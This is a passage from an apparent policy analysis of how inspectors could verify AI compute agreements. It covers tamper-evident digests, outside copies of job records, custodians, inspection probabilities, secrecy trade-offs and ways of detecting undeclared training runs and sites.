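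Ordinary nuclear accounting leaves much more time to alter records before they are reported. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe a rule that states report inventory changes within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. A change on 1 March might therefore not be reported until 30 April, 60 days later. A daily mailbox entry would shorten that delay to one day.

For undeclared production, Boyer and colleagues calculate the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r, where r is the number of random inspections, T is the number of days the evidence is present and T₀ is the number of days it could be present. In their example, a plant needs 19 days out of a possible 351 to produce enough undeclared uranium to matter. Thirteen inspections a year give about a 50% chance that at least one falls on those days.

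An AI laboratory's job table could serve as the mailbox, but a finished job leaves nothing like a cylinder behind, because the chips move on to other work. The laboratory would have to keep other evidence for a residence time, such as saved versions of the model and a list of its training data, so that inspectors could rerun part of the job. The formula gives the following chances that at least one of 13 random inspections a year will fall during a one-day job or its residence time:

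| Residence time | Chance of an inspection in time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| 7 days | 25% |
| 20 days | 54% |
| 90 days | 98% |

Boyer and colleagues had to limit residence times, the periods uranium must stay on site so that inspectors can check it, because operators want to ship it. Storing files doesn't delay anyone's work, so an agreement could require longer residence times and fewer inspections. If every file had to be kept for 90 days, even four randomly timed inspections a year would give a 68% chance that at least one took place while a given file was still stored.

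Even if inspectors arrived in time, they would still have to pick the right job to check. They could check every large job and a random sample of the rest. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using publicly available random numbers to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. Inspectors could choose jobs the same way, so that neither side could influence the sample.

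### Secrecy

A laboratory may object that outsiders could learn about its research from this material. Digests can hide what the records contain, but not when or how often they are submitted. If a laboratory lodged a digest for every job, a rival could see that the number of jobs had doubled in May. Daley notes that even a series of aggregate reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns in chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is.

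Sending one digest every hour, however busy the laboratory is, hides the timing of entries. To hide their number, the laboratory could add blank entries until each hour had 10,000. This would produce about 175 million entries over two years, and the laboratory would need 5.6 GB to store their digests. The custodian would still receive only one digest an hour. Philippe and colleagues use the same method in their design for North Korea, which divides the country into 151,200 grid points. Every point has an entry, including those with no nuclear site, so the size of the declaration does not reveal how many sites there are.

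Outside copies are a more serious problem because they contain the actual records. The laboratory could encrypt them, send them to one custodian and give the key to another. Neither custodian could read the copies alone, and the laboratory could not make them unreadable by destroying the key. The copies should also contain only what inspectors need. A job record can list the chips, the hours and a job number without the training code or the purpose of the experiment. Fischer and colleagues describe a comparable compromise that the IAEA has accepted, in which inspectors do not normally enter commercially sensitive "black-box" areas of a plant.

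Cryptography may eventually reduce disclosure further. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines digests with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A laboratory with such a system might prove that no job in its table exceeded 7,000 GPU-hours without disclosing any of the jobs, but the proof would not show that the table itself was accurate.

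None of this fully answers Daley's objection. A state has to consider what a rival might infer from the stored data years later, with better AI and other sources such as satellite images and hiring records. If it restricts the data for that reason, inspectors have more doubts and may demand more access. A fixed list of settings could slow this cycle, because each side would know in advance what the other would receive.

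### Large systems and short-lived machines

A cloud machine may exist for only 20 minutes, and the customer cannot access its local files afterward. Keeping large journals or nightly snapshots on thousands of such machines would be expensive and mostly pointless. It makes more sense to apply the settings to the scheduler, the job database and the central log server, and to require each machine to send its log to that server continuously. Cloud machines usually start from a shared template, so one baseline image of it can cover all of them.

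Hash trees remain practical for logs with very many records. *Right to History* (2026), which applies them to the actions of AI agents, cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. It also cites Certificate Transparency, whose public logs use hash trees to cover billions of the certificates that identify websites.

Storage is cheap compared with AI computing. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model on that data. Keeping everything for two years would add about half a percent, given their assumptions about drive prices. Job records are much smaller than usage data. The greater burden is probably the staff time needed to set up the system and explain anomalies, which these estimates do not cover.

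When a laboratory rents machines, inspectors can also check its logs against the cloud provider's records. Ansari notes that providers already collect chip-hours and hardware details for billing, and rates the use of these records as currently deployable. At two dollars an hour, the job in row 48,213 would cost $24,000, while the forged figure implies a bill of $2,400. The forger can't alter the provider's copy of the invoice unless the laboratory and the provider have the same owner. A laboratory that uses its own chips has no such invoice.

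### Maintenance and false alarms

Engineers routinely upgrade databases, replace disks and restore backups, and many of these jobs look like tampering. Inspectors who treated each job as a possible forgery would waste most of their time and might lose the laboratory's cooperation.

Nuclear law has a precedent for advance notice. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require an operator to declare the preliminary design as soon as it decides to change a nuclear facility's purpose or capacity, and the final design at least 200 days before the work starts. That is far too long for a database upgrade, but two weeks' notice should be practical for planned work. In an emergency, the laboratory could start immediately and report the work within a day.

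If the agreement required only notice, a forger could destroy remnants by announcing a rebuild or inventing an emergency. The laboratory should therefore have to lock a copy of the old files before starting a rebuild, to preserve the dead rows and old index entries that the rebuild removes. The forger could edit row 48,213 before making the copy, but the edited row would still fail the digest check.

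Outside copies can resolve other false alarms. If a disk fault changed one character in a job record, its digest would no longer match, but the custodian's copy would show which character changed, and the laboratory could restore the record. If a software upgrade has changed only the format of the dates, inspectors can convert them back and compute the digest again.

Some anomalies will remain unexplained, and states have to agree on how many they will tolerate. Daley recalls that in the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the US asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not results from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. States negotiating an AI agreement could have the same dispute over whether to tolerate, say, one unexplained mismatch in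 10,000 records. Joint trials on real record systems would at least show how often honest laboratories produce such mismatches.

### A state that controls the custodian

A custodian in the laboratory's own country may be independent of the laboratory but not of the government. During the Moscow case, Russia's Investigative Committee controlled the anti-doping laboratory and its servers. A state that wanted to hide a training run could order a domestic custodian to replace the digest from 14 March.

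Digests are easy to protect from replacement because they are small and reveal so little that even a rival can hold them. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the US and China lead a coalition of states. A laboratory in either country could send every digest to both governments and to the coalition's technical body. To replace the March digest, the forger would need all three to help, because a single unaltered copy would expose the change.

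A hostile custodian might also invent a digest to frame the laboratory. The laboratory can prevent this by signing each digest, since the custodian can't forge its signature. The custodian should return a signed receipt so that it can't later deny receiving the digest. Philippe and colleagues add that if states distrust each other's cryptography, each side can propose a hash function, and the parties can combine them so that the result is secure if either function is.

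Full copies are harder, because a state is unlikely to let a rival hold its laboratories' records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that could run computations without revealing the underlying data, using hardware and software that all sides have verified. If the states put it in a neutral country, it could store encrypted job records and run only agreed queries, such as whether any job exceeded the threshold. No such data centre exists yet, and they expect this kind of verification to take a few years of serious effort to develop. Until then, an agreement could keep the copies in the laboratory's country and send only their digests abroad. The state could still destroy the copies, but any alteration would be detectable from the digests.

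### Missing records and undeclared sites

Storage settings cannot preserve a record that nobody made or correct one that was false when it was written. Ansari finds that AI rules in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

Inspectors could compare the job table with measurements of the chips. A laboratory with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so a hidden job of 12,000 GPU-hours would be only 0.17% of the total. Meters and estimates would have to be extremely accurate to reveal it. On the day it ran, however, the job would occupy 5% of the chips, so inspectors should compare hourly figures, not monthly totals. Even hourly figures may leave a lot of room to hide a job. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 operations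 might use 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest laboratory could exaggerate the repetition to make room for another job.

Employees may notice false declarations that the meters don't detect. Baker and colleagues describe a supervised room where employees could read the laboratory's declarations about their own work. Inspectors would not see the declarations, but they would take a digest to confirm that the laboratory had made the same claims elsewhere. An engineer who remembered running 500 chips for a day would see that a declared 1,200 GPU-hours was wrong and could report it confidentially. This works only if at least one employee is willing to speak up.

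Undeclared sites are the largest gap. Scher considers secret data centres, which could be very small, the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so a site could cross the approval threshold without exceeding the chip limit. Scher also cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop.

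Digests can help a little once somebody suspects a particular site. In the scheme by Philippe and colleagues, a state commits at the beginning to a complete list of its sites without revealing it. If a rival detects suspicious activity, it supplies the coordinates, and the state has to prove whether that location is on the list. If the location is not listed, a special inspection follows. The state cannot add the site afterwards and claim that it was always on the list. Finding the site still depends on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and chip-sales records.

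### Ranking the settings

If an agreement could include only some of the settings, this order would probably give the most protection for the cost against an informed forger:

1. Hourly digests come first because they cover every type of record, cost almost nothing and reveal little.
2. Outside copies of finished job records preserve the original figures, which digests can't do. They rank second only because of the loss of secrecy.
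3. Notice before rebuilds costs some planning time but prevents many false alarms, and the locked copy preserves remnants that would otherwise disappear.
4. Administrator logs sent outside at once are useful for working out who made a change. They are intrusive, and a forger who works offline can avoid many of the entries.
5. A baseline image is a one-off expense. It becomes much more valuable if the laboratory also archives its transaction logs.
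6. Archived transaction logs give the most detailed history of a database, but they are large, contain sensitive data and take skill to interpret.
7. Snapshots are easier to read than transaction logs but have gaps between them. For the job table alone, the outside copies already do most of the same work.
8. Larger journals come last because they record little about a file's contents and stay on machines that the forger controls.

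Larger journals and administrator logs would rank higher for a laboratory whose management was honest but worried about a single dishonest engineer, because the engineer might not know about them or have the access to change them.
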